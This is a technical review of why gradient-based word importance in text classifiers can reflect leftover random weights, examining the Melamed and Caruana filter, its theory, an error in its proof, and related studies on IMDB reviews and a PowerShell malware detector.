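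However, the earlier theorem concerns the weights divided by their overall length, which grows without limit. The perpendicular weights can stay exactly where they started and still become a negligible share of the total. Because the ranking of words depends on that share, this objection would be serious if training ran for long enough, but in practice it may not. The derivative of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the logit for the correct class grows, and at a logit of 10 it is already below 0.00005, so the weights almost stop moving. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights still have an effect in any finite training run.

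In their own theorem, off-manifold sensitivity has a second source, which doesn't depend on the starting weights. They assume the data form several clusters, each with one label. Within a cluster, the inputs vary in only a few directions, apart from slight noise. Each cluster is shifted by its own random offset, which can point in any direction in the input space. The offsets help predict the label, so training builds them into the weights.

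Haldar and colleagues define the dimension gap $g$ as the number of input dimensions minus the number of dimensions $r$ in which the underlying signal varies. For a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained to convergence, they prove upper bounds on the smallest off-manifold change that flips a label. The bound on the largest change to any single input coordinate is of order

$$\frac{r\sqrt{\log g}}{g\,\tau}$$

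where $\tau$ is the typical size of a cluster's offset in each coordinate. The assumptions require $\tau$ to shrink as the input dimension grows, but the bound still goes to zero as the gap widens. The corresponding bound on the L2 length of the change falls at first and then levels off.

Unlike leftover weights, these learned sensitivities can help explain a prediction. Within a cluster, the data never vary along the offsets, but they do vary along them from one cluster to another, and that variation is informative about the label. A large gradient in such a direction can therefore reflect a difference between the classes that the network learned.

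In simulations with 1,000 points and a 100-dimensional signal, smaller starting weights and weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust. This fits the idea that the sensitivity was learned. It doesn't contradict the experiments of Melamed and colleagues, because their data had no such offsets.

Haldar and colleagues also widened the gap in real images. They added a plain grey border to MNIST digits, which adds pixels but no information, and found that smaller changes then fooled the network. In another test, they trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels. By one estimate, the number of dimensions in which the images varied rose only from 29 to 31, while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200. The networks were about 99 percent accurate at every resolution, but the high-resolution ones were easier to fool.

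Part of the resolution result may come from the test's cap on the change to each pixel, which permits a larger total change when there are more pixels. The border experiment is stronger on this point because it gave the same result when the cap applied to the total L2 change. Neither experiment shows whether the cause was leftover weights or learned offsets. All these image networks were convolutional, so they applied the same first-layer weights to many parts of the image, and no first-layer weight acted only on the border.

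### Deeper networks

The fixed output layer and the single hidden layer make the proof simpler, but the leftover gradient doesn't depend on them. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to the values that the first-layer neurons compute before the ReLU. The off-manifold gradient of the input is then the sum of the $\hat{w}_i$, each multiplied by the matching entry of $\delta$. He and colleagues' result says that the $\hat{w}_i$ stay at their starting values at any depth. Those values also have no influence on $\delta$, for the same reason as before, so

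$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x_0)\|_2^2 = \frac{\ell}{d}\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

For the network that Melamed et al. studied, $\|\delta\|_2^2 = k/m$, which recovers their formula. In other networks, training changes the later layers, which can lengthen or shorten $\delta$. He et al. derive an upper bound on off-subspace variation in deep ReLU networks that includes the product of the later layers' weight norms, but they describe it as far from tight. For deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, they prove that training can shrink or enlarge the off-manifold gradient, depending on the starting weights.

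Melamed and colleagues trained a five-layer ReLU network on seven points along a line in a plane. After ordinary training, the boundary between the two predicted classes passed close to the points. With smaller starting weights or L2 regularisation, the boundary crossed the line almost at right angles, so moving a point off the line would rarely change its predicted class. This suggests that both remedies can work in deeper networks, though the experiment was very small.

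Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give a more general proof for weight decay in deep linear networks. They studied networks that reconstruct a signal from incomplete measurements, with every layer trained, and proved that training has two phases. In the first, the reconstruction error falls quickly. In the second, the network's response to inputs perpendicular to the data shrinks to a very low level, while the error may rise slightly. The two phases together take on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, so a much shorter run gets little of the benefit. In a simulation with data from three separate 5-dimensional subspaces, weight decay also made a ReLU network more resistant to noise, but they did not prove this result.

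### Data that are not exactly flat, and other optimisers

Real data rarely fit a flat subspace exactly. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 principal directions account for 95 percent of the variance, and the other 631 account for the remaining 5 percent. Weights in these nearly empty directions do change, but slowly. For deep linear networks, He and colleagues prove that the time these weights need to settle grows as $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data in those directions. If $\sigma$ is one twentieth of the standard deviation in the main directions, settling takes about 400 times as long.

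Training until the weights settle doesn't always make them small in the nearly empty directions. With $N$ training examples, the final weights in those directions can be as large as a constant times $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$, because the network fits chance correlations between the noise and the labels. For $\sigma = 0.05$, $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$ is 2 with 100 examples and 0.2 with 10,000. Extra data helped much less in experiments with ReLU networks, where the squared change in output off the subspace fell roughly as $N^{-0.4}$, compared with $N^{-1}$ for linear networks.

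In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) analyse two-layer networks whose data fill the input space unevenly. They prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the first-layer weights is close to a sum of two simple terms, each aligned with a direction determined by the data. A gradient step therefore mostly changes the weights in a few directions, even when the data vary at least a little in every direction. Weight decay and input noise both change the balance between the two terms.

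The frozen-weight argument also depends on the optimiser. It needs every update to be a sum of training inputs, and Adam, on which AdamW is based, does not meet this condition because it rescales each coordinate separately. Suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 0.1). Plain gradient descent can only move a weight vector along that line. Adam's first step has the same size in both coordinates, so it goes along (1, 1), and its component perpendicular to the data is more than half its length. The step therefore changes the perpendicular weights, although nothing in the data has pushed them towards useful values.

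Curved data are harder to analyse. If the inputs lie on a circle in a plane, the off-manifold direction at any point is away from the centre. Inputs elsewhere on the circle vary in that direction, so training changes the weights in that direction too, and the proof fails. Melamed and colleagues leave general curved manifolds as an open problem.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs stay fixed during training. A text classifier usually trains its embeddings along with its other weights, so the data subspace can move. Embeddings may have used a direction earlier in training that none use at the end, and the weights in that direction would then reflect those earlier embeddings.

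## Which directions count as off the data in text

The theory needs directions in which the training data never vary, but these are not obvious for text. Harbecke observed that texts are isolated points in embedding space. An isolated point has no tangent space, so strictly speaking every direction is off-manifold. To split a gradient usefully into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, we need a larger set to stand in for the data manifold, and the choice of set affects how much of the gradient counts as off-manifold.

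### Substitutes for a tangent space

Melamed and Caruana use the linear span of whole embedded documents, so a direction in their data subspace can involve many words at once.

We could instead take the span of the embeddings that occur at one position in the text. Harbecke notes that an embedding generally has fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has words. With 64 coordinates, the embeddings of 65 different words are enough to vary in every direction, unless they happen to lie in a smaller flat subspace. Vocabularies usually contain thousands of words, so a position that reviews regularly fill may have no off-manifold directions.

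Defining the on-manifold directions by possible word swaps gives the same answer if any word can replace any other, because the differences between embeddings then cover the same directions. The answer is very different if we allow only plausible replacements. For example, if ten words could replace "poor" in "a poor story line", the swaps cover at most 10 of the 64 dimensions, so at least 54 are off-manifold.

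Another option is to count the directions from an input to its nearest neighbours in the training data as on-manifold. Melamed and Caruana cite a 2018 study by Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber as an attempt to explore the data manifold this way. The number of on-manifold dimensions then can't exceed the number of neighbours the analyst chooses. Some researchers instead look for the manifold in a language model's internal representations, where the points may form curved sets.

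Only some of these substitutes fit the argument about leftover starting weights, which requires a direction that no training input uses. If "Tuesday" is not a plausible replacement for "poor" in this review, the direction from "poor" to "Tuesday" may lie outside the set of plausible swaps. But both words occur elsewhere in the training data, so training can adjust the weights along that direction. A gradient perpendicular to every plausible swap is irrelevant to realistic edits of this review, but the network could still have learned it. Nearest neighbours have the same limitation because they describe the data around a single input, while the argument needs a span that covers all the training data.

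### What the principal components show

As evidence that film reviews have such a span, Melamed and Caruana applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the embedded IMDB reviews. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the data lie in a flat subspace of 6,000 dimensions, the first 6,000 components account for all the variance.

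The first 4,000 of the 32,000 possible components (500 positions × 64 coordinates) accounted for 95 percent of the variance, and the first 6,000 for practically all of it. Taken at face value, this leaves at least 26,000 dimensions, or 81 percent of the input space, off the manifold.

The data subspace has no sharp boundary. Components 4,001 to 6,000 share the last 5 percent of the variance, so on average each has about a tenth as much variance as each of the first 4,000. If the result He and colleagues proved for deep linear networks carries over, the weights in those directions would take about ten times as long to settle.

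Melamed and Caruana point out that nobody can calculate the exact number of off-manifold dimensions in a real dataset. If the data manifold is curved, PCA may count too few. A circle, for example, has only one tangent direction at each point, but PCA needs two components to describe it. Using too few reviews could make PCA count too many off-manifold dimensions, because PCA on $n$ reviews can't find more than $n - 1$ components with any variance. The full collection of 50,000 reviews could vary along all 32,000 dimensions, but a sample of about 6,000 would bring the curve to 100 percent by component 6,000 no matter what the reviews contained. Melamed and Caruana don't report how many reviews they used.

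### How much of the pattern is padding

Padding could also make the subspace look smaller. Every position after the end of a short review (or before its start, depending on the program) holds the same padding embedding. If every review has padding at a given position, that position's 64 coordinates never vary, so PCA counts them all as off-manifold.

The 6,000 dimensions that PCA found are about as many as 94 positions have in total, since 94 × 64 = 6,016. The same curve could therefore come from two very different datasets:

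| | Reviews fill all 500 positions | Reviews fill only 94 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in use at each filled position | 12 | 64 |
| Dimensions in use overall | 6,000 | 6,016 |
| Off-manifold dimensions at each word | 52 | 0 |
| Off-manifold dimensions at each padded position | no padding | 64 |

In the first dataset, most of the directions at every word are off-manifold. In the second, all the off-manifold directions belong to padding, which explanations of the text leave out. Melamed and Caruana partly acknowledge this problem by saying they expect fewer off-manifold dimensions for the text alone, but they don't estimate how many.

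The review they use as their main example has about 84 words, so at least 416 of its 500 positions would be padding. Most IMDB reviews are longer. An O'Reilly tutorial reports that 25,000 training reviews have a median length of 178 words, and that three quarters have at least 130. Half the reviews would therefore reach position 178, and the positions up to there have 11,392 coordinates, so padding alone would not end the curve at 6,000.

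Preprocessing, such as removing common words, can shorten reviews considerably. Analytics Vidhya's *Sentiment Analysis with LSTM* (2022), a tutorial on the same type of classifier, reports an average of about 120 words per review. Padding could explain the whole curve only if nearly all reviews had fewer than about 94 words, so even this average is too long. But padding may not be the only cause, since a limited sample of reviews would also lower the number of components, as would embeddings that vary much more in some of their 64 directions than in others.

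Melamed and Caruana don't give the lengths of their preprocessed reviews, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed. Repeating the PCA on only the positions that nearly every review fills would remove most of the effect of padding. The existing measurement fits the theory but is weak evidence that the words themselves have many off-manifold directions.

### How much leftover noise each word would get

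Suppose the measurement is right, and the 26,000 off-manifold dimensions are spread evenly over the text. Each word then has 52 of them. Melamed and Caruana expect the off-manifold gradient to remain relatively large when divided among the words, but they don't calculate its size for each word. The estimate below is not theirs. It puts their dimensions into the formula for the two-layer network with half the neurons active:

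$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_j^{\text{off}}\|_2^2 = \frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{52}{d} = 0.5 \times \frac{52}{32{,}000} \approx 0.00081$$

The typical off-manifold norm is the square root of this, about 0.029 per word. The norm of a random vector with 52 independent Gaussian coordinates varies by about $1/\sqrt{2 \times 52}$ of its average, or 10 percent. In an 84-word review, the noisiest word would typically have about a quarter more noise than the average word. The theory therefore predicts nearly the same amount of noise for every word.

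Whether this floor matters depends on how strongly the network responds to real changes in the text. Suppose each embedding has a length of about 8, which gives the whole input a length of $\sqrt{32{,}000} \approx 179$, the scale the theory assumes. Two unrelated words are then about 11 apart. If swapping one for the other changes the logit by 1, the average slope along the line between them is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the on-manifold gradient must average at least that much along the line, about three times the noise floor. A swap that changes the logit by 0.3 needs an average slope of only 0.027, roughly equal to the floor.

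The noise would therefore scramble the order of words with weak effects, but a word with a strong effect should usually stand out above it. But if a review's logit responds very little to small changes, even though swapping whole words has large effects, noise could determine the entire ranking. Under this theory, though, a word far above the noise floor would get most of its gradient from on-manifold directions. Melamed and Caruana plotted the word gradient norms of a review and saw a clear gap between small and large values, which an even noise floor would not produce.

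The estimated floor of 0.029 would change if reviews fill some positions more often than others. It could fall to zero at a position that nearly every review fills, which might have no off-manifold directions, and rise to 0.032 at one that only the longest reviews reach, which might have almost 64. In a long review, words near the rarely filled end could therefore have larger gradients than equally unimportant words elsewhere.

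### Why the estimate may not fit an LSTM

The classifier that Melamed and Caruana explained is an LSTM, and the two-layer theory doesn't describe its structure. The theory's network has separate weights for each position. An LSTM multiplies the embedding at every position by the same weight matrix $W$. If $\delta_j$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to $W x_j$, the chain rule gives

$$g_j = W^\top \delta_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j \, x_j^\top$$

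The second formula shows that a step of gradient descent changes each row of $W$ by a combination of embeddings from all positions. A direction keeps its starting weights only if it is perpendicular to every embedding in the training data. Padding can't keep any weights at their starting values in this network, because padded positions use the same weights as positions that hold words. If the embeddings span all 64 dimensions, no direction keeps its starting weights. The gradient can still be large in directions that whole documents never take, but trained weights would then be the cause.

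Some noise could remain in directions where the embeddings vary only slightly, since training changes the weights in those directions slowly. By the first formula, this noise would grow with the length of $\delta_j$, which may differ greatly between positions. A few neutral words could then have unusually large gradients, which the estimate for the two-layer network rules out. However, $\delta_j$ also multiplies the trained weights, so where it is large, the network would tend to be sensitive to on-manifold changes too.

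Training the embeddings makes it even less likely that there are directions in which they don't vary. If a word occurs once in a review, the derivative of the loss with respect to its embedding is its word gradient multiplied by $\partial L / \partial f$. Gradient descent therefore moves the embedding along the word gradient, including any off-manifold part. Words that appear mostly in positive reviews tend to move in the opposite direction from words that appear mostly in negative ones, so the embeddings begin to vary in new directions. Embeddings that start at random values may vary in all 64 dimensions even before training.

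These points make it doubtful that the proof for two-layer networks explains the LSTM's rankings, although a related effect might. Melamed and Caruana list how gradients behave in text-classification networks as a topic for future research.

### Tangent spaces inside language models

Language models compute a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. The hidden states that occur at a given layer occupy only a small part of the available space, and researchers call this set the layer's activation manifold. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) estimated the manifold's tangent spaces in two ways in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*.

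For each token, their main method finds the nearest other tokens by embedding and applies PCA to this small group. They call the result a secant space because it consists of directions between separate points, whereas a tangent space requires points that are arbitrarily close together. They then use the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the embeddings) to carry these directions forward to a later layer, and keep the strongest ones. The other method applies PCA directly to the nearest hidden states in a large collection of texts.

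Mackey and colleagues tested both methods on a small network with 16-dimensional hidden states and a known structure. The network had to add numbers modulo 53 and reproduce a separate list of 8 numbers. It did the addition by placing the numbers on circles. The first method recovered the known structure almost perfectly. The second was noisier because some of the nearest hidden states belonged to a different piece of the manifold.

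The experiment also showed that information can lie perpendicular to the tangent space. When Mackey and colleagues kept only the tangent part of each hidden state, the network still reproduced the list, but its addition fell to chance level. Keeping only the perpendicular part left addition unaffected but made the network worse at reproducing the list. This happens because, on a circle around the origin, the vector from the centre to a point is perpendicular to the tangent at that point, and this vector encodes the number the network is working with. So on curved data, a direction can be off-manifold at one point and still be essential to the task.

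For larger models, Mackey and colleagues studied the J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to turn a hidden state into a ranking of the vocabulary's tokens. It averages the Jacobian from one layer to the last layer over many texts and uses this average to estimate the hidden state's effect on the output. Mackey and colleagues split the Jacobian into on-manifold and off-manifold parts in versions of Qwen, OLMo and Llama with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and compared the token rankings on six sets of test prompts. Using the on-manifold part alone made the rankings substantially worse. Much of the useful information came from the off-manifold part, although they had expected the on-manifold part to carry most of it.

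In individual texts, the sizes of the on-manifold and off-manifold parts were roughly in line with their numbers of dimensions, so the off-manifold part was not unusually large. The difference arose from averaging across texts, because on-manifold derivatives increasingly cancelled each other out in the middle and later layers, while off-manifold derivatives cancelled less. The hidden states showed a different pattern. In Qwen, removing their off-manifold part improved the rankings on five of the six sets and made no difference on the sixth.

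Random starting weights contain no information about which tokens a text is leading up to, so they can't explain why the off-manifold derivatives were useful. Mackey and colleagues think these derivatives reflect training, which favours simple functions and so also shapes the network's behaviour off the manifold. They also found that the model's outputs don't determine this behaviour. They changed what the J-lens showed for a sentence by adjusting a small number of weights in the Llama model, while the model's output stayed almost the same.

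Their definition of off-manifold is local, so training on other texts could have shaped the weights in the off-manifold directions. The finding is therefore compatible with leftover noise in directions that no text uses. The finding also concerns derivatives averaged over many texts, which can cancel each other out. This cancellation doesn't occur in a word ranking, because the ranking uses the gradient for a single text.

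## Filtering words by gradient size and by agreement between retrained networks

In text, it is hard to tell which directions are off the data manifold, so we can't calculate the off-manifold part of a word gradient and subtract it. Melamed and Caruana's method instead discards words with unusually large gradients and, among the rest, looks for words whose gradients point the same way in several networks. If off-manifold gradients come from random starting weights, they should differ between networks trained on the same data from different starting weights.

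### How the filter works

The method needs the classifier we want to explain and $t$ retrained networks. For a given text, it has four steps:

1. Compute the word gradient $g_j$ of every word in the classifier, and the corresponding gradient $g_j^{(i)}$ in each retrained network $i$.
2. Discard every word whose gradient norm in the classifier is not below a threshold $T$.
3. Score each remaining word by how well its gradients agree in direction.
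4. Return the $k$ words with the highest scores.

The score in step 3 is the mean absolute cosine similarity:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{|g_j \cdot g_j^{(i)}|}{\|g_j\|_2 \, \|g_j^{(i)}\|_2}$$

It is 1 if every retrained network's gradient lies along the same line as the classifier's, and 0 if every one is perpendicular to the classifier's. The invented figures below illustrate the method with a threshold of 0.1.

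| Word | Gradient norm | Mean absolute cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| getting | 1.00 | 0.11 | discarded |
| awful | 0.60 | 0.80 | discarded |
| poor | 0.08 | 0.70 | ranked first |
| the | 0.01 | 0.50 | ranked second |

The method removes "getting", as intended. It also removes "awful", whose gradient is large because all the networks have learned to respond to the word. It ranks "the" second, although the classifier hardly responds to it, because step 3 ignores gradient length and step 2 has no lower limit.

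A short calculation shows what the score measures if the theory is right. Suppose the classifier and a retrained network have the same on-manifold gradient $a$ at some word, and independent off-manifold gradients of equal length $\|b\|_2$. The off-manifold parts contribute nothing to the dot product on average, so

$$\cos(g_j, g_j^{(i)}) \approx \frac{\|a\|_2^2}{\|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2}$$

This is the on-manifold share of the squared norm. A high score would then mean that little of the gradient is leftover noise, which is different from the word having a large effect on the prediction. Take a classifier that averages the embeddings of all the words and applies a single linear layer. Every word gradient is the same vector, so every word gets the same score, whether it is "awful" or "the". (Gradient norm can't separate the words in this classifier either, but gradient × input can.)

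The absolute value is an odd choice. If moving an embedding in some direction raises the logit in one network and lowers it in another, the score counts this as perfect agreement.

### The threshold of 0.1

Melamed and Caruana justify step 2 with an argument about scale. If typical inputs are about $\sqrt{d}$ apart and their logits differ by a moderate amount, the average slope between them is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The off-manifold gradient of the whole input doesn't shrink like this as $d$ grows, so it should be much larger, and they expect its share at each word to be much larger too. They suggest a threshold of order $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of coordinates in an embedding. This is 0.125 for $p = 64$, but only up to an unknown constant factor, so they advise choosing the threshold by looking at the data.

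They plotted a histogram of the word gradient norms in their film review and saw a clear gap around 0.1, with many words below it and a few far above it. For PowerShell scripts, their second type of text, the histogram drops sharply above 0.1, and they used the same threshold. A sharp drop supports a threshold less strongly than a gap does, because many skewed distributions have one.

Melamed and Caruana normalised the norms in the histogram "using $L_\infty$ norm for convenience", which most naturally means they divided all the norms in a text by the largest one. The word with the largest norm then always gets a value of 1, so the method always discards it, even in a review where that word alone decides the label. A relative threshold is also unrelated to $1/\sqrt{p}$, which describes absolute norms.

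The theory doesn't support step 2 even on an absolute scale. For the two-layer network, the estimated noise floor of about 0.029 per word is well below 0.125, so a word with only leftover noise would pass the filter. The floor is also nearly the same for every word, so step 2 would mostly discard words with large on-manifold gradients, which are the words the network responds to most. The step can help only if the off-manifold gradient is concentrated at a few words, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

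### The theorem on independence

The case for step 3 is better. Melamed and Caruana consider two networks of the kind that Melamed and colleagues studied, with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and output weights fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Training leaves the perpendicular parts of the first-layer weights at their starting values, and each network drew these values separately. The two off-manifold gradients at any input in the data subspace, $\tilde g_1$ and $\tilde g_2$, are therefore independent random vectors with $\ell$ coordinates. The theorem bounds the chance that they have a large dot product:

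$$\Pr\left[\,|\tilde g_1 \cdot \tilde g_2| \ge \frac{\sqrt{2\ell}}{d}\,\right] \le e^{-\ell/16} + 2e^{-m/2}$$

With $\ell = 26{,}000$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the right-hand side is about $10^{-217}$.

The proof contains an error that makes this bound far too small. Write $A$ for the sum of the perpendicular weight vectors of the active neurons in the first network, each with the sign of its output weight, and $B$ for the same sum in the second network. Each output weight has size $1/\sqrt{m}$, so each gradient contributes one factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$:

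$$\tilde g_1 \cdot \tilde g_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \; A \cdot B = \frac{1}{m} \, A \cdot B$$

The proof has $1/m^2$ in place of $1/m$. The coordinates of $A$ and $B$ have variances $k_1/d$ and $k_2/d$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of active neurons. The standard deviation of $A \cdot B$ is thus $\sqrt{\ell k_1 k_2}/d$, and that of the dot product of the gradients is

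$$\frac{\sqrt{\ell \, k_1 k_2}}{m \, d}$$

If half the neurons are active in both networks, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{\ell}/(2d)$. The theorem's limit of $\sqrt{2\ell}/d$ is only 2.8 times as large, and a roughly normal variable exceeds 2.8 standard deviations about 0.5 percent of the time. If all the neurons are active, it exceeds the limit about 16 percent of the time. Neither percentage falls as the networks get wider or the number of off-manifold dimensions grows. Correcting the factor in the lemma used in the proof gives a last term of $2e^{-m^2/(2k_1k_2)}$, which is 0.27 when half the neurons are active.

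The corollary about cosine similarity has the same problem. It bounds the cosine by a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, except with exponentially small probability. But the cosine between two random directions in $\ell$ dimensions has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Its absolute value exceeds $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ about 32 percent of the time and $2/\sqrt{\ell}$ about 5 percent of the time, and these probabilities don't shrink toward zero as $\ell$ grows.

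Two independently trained networks of this type still have nearly perpendicular off-manifold gradients, which is the conclusion that matters for the method. With $\ell = 26{,}000$, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.006, and the chance that its absolute value exceeds 0.05 is below 1 in $10^{15}$. The chance of exceeding any fixed positive threshold falls exponentially as $\ell$ grows.

### What happens with 64 coordinates

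The theorem concerns the gradient of the whole text, but the algorithm compares the gradients of single words, which have 64 coordinates each. Random directions are much less reliably perpendicular in so few dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems, gives the exact distribution of the cosine $z$ between two random vectors with $p$ coordinates. Its density is proportional to

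$$(1 - z^2)^{(p-3)/2}$$

and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{p}$. For $p = 64$ the standard deviation is 0.125 and the mean absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi p)} \approx 0.10$. A word whose gradients are completely unrelated in the different networks would thus score about 0.10, not 0.

Scores also vary around this average by chance, and the method picks out the highest ones. In an 84-word review where all the gradients are unrelated, the top score would typically be about 0.33 with one retrained network, 0.19 with five and 0.14 with twenty. By the formula for the on-manifold share, a word whose leftover noise is twice as long as its on-manifold gradient should score about 0.2, so with five retrained networks it would be hard to distinguish from the highest-scoring word with unrelated gradients.

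The study of search systems treats a cosine as meaningful only if it is more than three standard deviations from zero. For a single pair of 64-dimensional gradients, that cutoff would be 0.375. Melamed and Caruana apply no such cutoff and don't report the scores of the words they selected. The algorithm returns $k$ words if enough pass the threshold, even if none scores above chance. Averaging the signed cosines would remove the floor of 0.10, because the cosines between unrelated gradients would then average zero.

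### A film review and a malicious script

Melamed and Caruana demonstrated the method on two classifiers, with one text for each. The first was an LSTM for IMDB reviews, built from a public notebook and trained for 50 epochs. Its text was the scathing Steven Seagal film review in which the largest gradients fell on neutral words. Melamed and Caruana marked the ten words with the largest gradient norms and the ten that their method selected. They report that the second set clearly relates to negative sentiment, and give "poor story" and "impossible plot" as examples.

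The second classifier detects malicious scripts written in PowerShell, a language that network administrators use to automate tasks on many computers. The example script chooses a security protocol for network connections, downloads a text file, decodes and decrypts it, and runs the result as a program. The largest gradient norms were on the first few tokens, which set up the connection and are common in harmless scripts. The filter selected "URI" (the address of the download), "Convert", "FromBase64String", "UTF8" and "Invoke-Expression" (the command that runs the decrypted program). Melamed and Caruana call this an excellent explanation.

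In both cases they judged the words by eye, which tests plausibility, and they report no measure of faithfulness. They could have measured it, for example, by deleting the ten words chosen by each method and comparing the changes in the logit. They also don't report results for each step alone, so it is unclear whether the selections improved because of the agreement between networks or just because the method excluded the words with the largest gradients.

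The malware example shows why plausibility is a risky standard. Melamed and Caruana imagine a detector that recognises a malicious script by variable names such as "harmful_item". An attacker could defeat this detector by renaming the variables, so Melamed and Caruana want to be sure that a detector responds to the harmful commands. An explanation therefore has to reveal when the detector is using the wrong evidence. If we choose an explanation method because it highlights harmful commands, we may choose one that highlights them whether or not the detector uses them. The protocol setting at the top of the script could be a real case of wrong evidence. If many malicious scripts in the training data start with that line and few harmless ones do, a classifier might well rely on it, and the gradient norm would then be correct to highlight it.

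### LIME and SHAP chose some of the same words

Melamed and Caruana also explained both texts with LIME and SHAP, which in their usual form for text don't use gradients. LIME deletes random sets of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model to the results. SHAP estimates each word's average effect when it joins different combinations of the other words. Both methods chose a few of the words with large gradient norms. In the script, they also chose punctuation and the standard placeholders that replace private user information during preprocessing.

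Melamed and Caruana conclude that LIME and SHAP share the bias of the gradient norm. They say one can show this for simple cases but don't give the analysis. The claim could hold for the two-layer network, which has separate weights for each position. A review with half its words missing may lie outside the span of the training reviews, and leftover weights would then affect the output.

The classifier may instead rely on the words in question. LIME and SHAP measure how the prediction changes when words are removed, so if they give a neutral word a high score, the simplest explanation is that the prediction changes without it. Leftover weights are an unlikely cause in an LSTM, which uses the same weights at every position. Deleting words produces another sequence of embeddings that all occurred in training, and weights perpendicular to those embeddings can't affect the output. The placeholders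 in the script may also be real evidence of the class, if they are more common in one class than in the other.

Experiments with other classifiers support this second reading. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, replaced the words of IMDB reviews one by one with an "unknown" token until the predicted label changed. This took on average 10 to 19 percent of the words in the order given by SHAP, depending on the model, and 58 to 66 percent in random order. The words that SHAP ranks highly therefore tend to affect the model's prediction, at least when they are removed.

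The overlap is weak evidence for either reading. Melamed and Caruana don't count the shared words, and two random sets of ten words from an 84-word review would share 1.2 on average. Their verdicts on individual words are also debatable. They call LIME's negative score for "plot" a mistake, but they list "impossible plot" among the successes of their own method. They also object that LIME gives opposite signs to "gets" and "getting", which they consider neutral. But "gets" occurs in the sentence in which the reviewer gives the film 1 out of 10, so it could help a network classify the review.

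### Networks that rely on different words

Step 3 treats disagreement between networks as a sign of leftover noise, but networks may also disagree because they rely on different words. A scathing review contains many negative phrases, and a network needs only some of them to get the label right. Zafar and colleagues suggest this redundancy as one reason explanations differ between retrained text classifiers.

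Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained language models, including BERT, on four datasets. They trained each classifier twice, with different random starting weights in the layers added on top of the pretrained model. The two versions agreed on 88 to 98 percent of predictions. For texts on which the versions agreed, the researchers compared the top-ranked quarter of words from each version using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The average similarity was 68 percent for gradient norm and 65 percent for SHAP, compared with about 14 percent expected for two random quarters. SHAP uses no gradients, but its rankings changed about as much between networks, which is hard to explain by off-manifold gradients alone.

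Other types of data give similar results. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes five LSTMs trained on the same course data from different random seeds. They performed equally well, but the importance of individual features varied widely between them. It varied much less when only the explanation method's random seed changed, so most of the variation came from the networks. In image classification, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing only the starting weights often changed the attributions markedly, even when two networks predicted the same class.

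If the networks rely on different words, the filter removes words that matter to the classifier being explained. Suppose our classifier responds strongly to "CHEEZIEST" and none of the retrained networks do. The word's gradients would differ across the networks, so the filter would give it a low score even though it contributed to this classifier's answer. The filter is better suited to finding evidence that most networks trained on the data would use. This can help someone studying the data, but a developer fixing a particular malware detector needs to know what that detector does.

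### Agreement without relevance

Networks can also agree on words that have nothing to do with the task. Zafar and colleagues compared each trained classifier with an untrained one, which had the same pretrained model but random weights in the added layers. The untrained classifier's accuracy was usually very poor, but the average similarity of the top words by gradient norm was 69 percent, about the same as between two trained classifiers. For SHAP, similarity fell from 65 percent between two trained classifiers to 29 percent between a trained and an untrained one. Much of the agreement in gradient norm therefore seems to come from the shared pretrained model rather than the task.

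In one of their examples, two trained classifiers both gave a positive rating to a sentence that calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". The only tokens with gradient norms in the top quarter for both classifiers were "yarn" and the "at" in the opening words, "at heart". The pieces of "deftly", probably the clearest praise in the sentence, were in the top quarter for only one. These comparisons use gradient norms, while the filter compares gradient directions, so they don't show what the filter would have chosen.

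*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) compared directions in image classifiers. For each image, BenShmuel found the small change that would alter a network's prediction, and measured the angle between the changes for two networks with independent starting weights. Before training, the average angle was close to 90 degrees, as expected of random directions. After one training step on pictures of cats and dogs, it was below 40 degrees (a cosine above 0.77), although the two networks were trained on different pictures and their accuracy was still at chance.

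BenShmuel traced this to the first training steps, which change the first-layer weights of both networks in similar directions. Like the filter, the measurement ignored the sign, so opposite directions counted as agreement. It also didn't separate the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradients. The result is therefore compatible with the theorem on independence, but it shows that two networks can have closely aligned gradients before either has learned anything useful.

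The effect was stronger with the Adam optimiser than with plain gradient descent. Adam may also undermine the theorem more directly, because it can change the weights in directions perpendicular to the data. In the earlier example with inputs along (1, 0.1), Adam would change these components of the weights along the same line in two networks, so their off-manifold gradients would no longer be independent.

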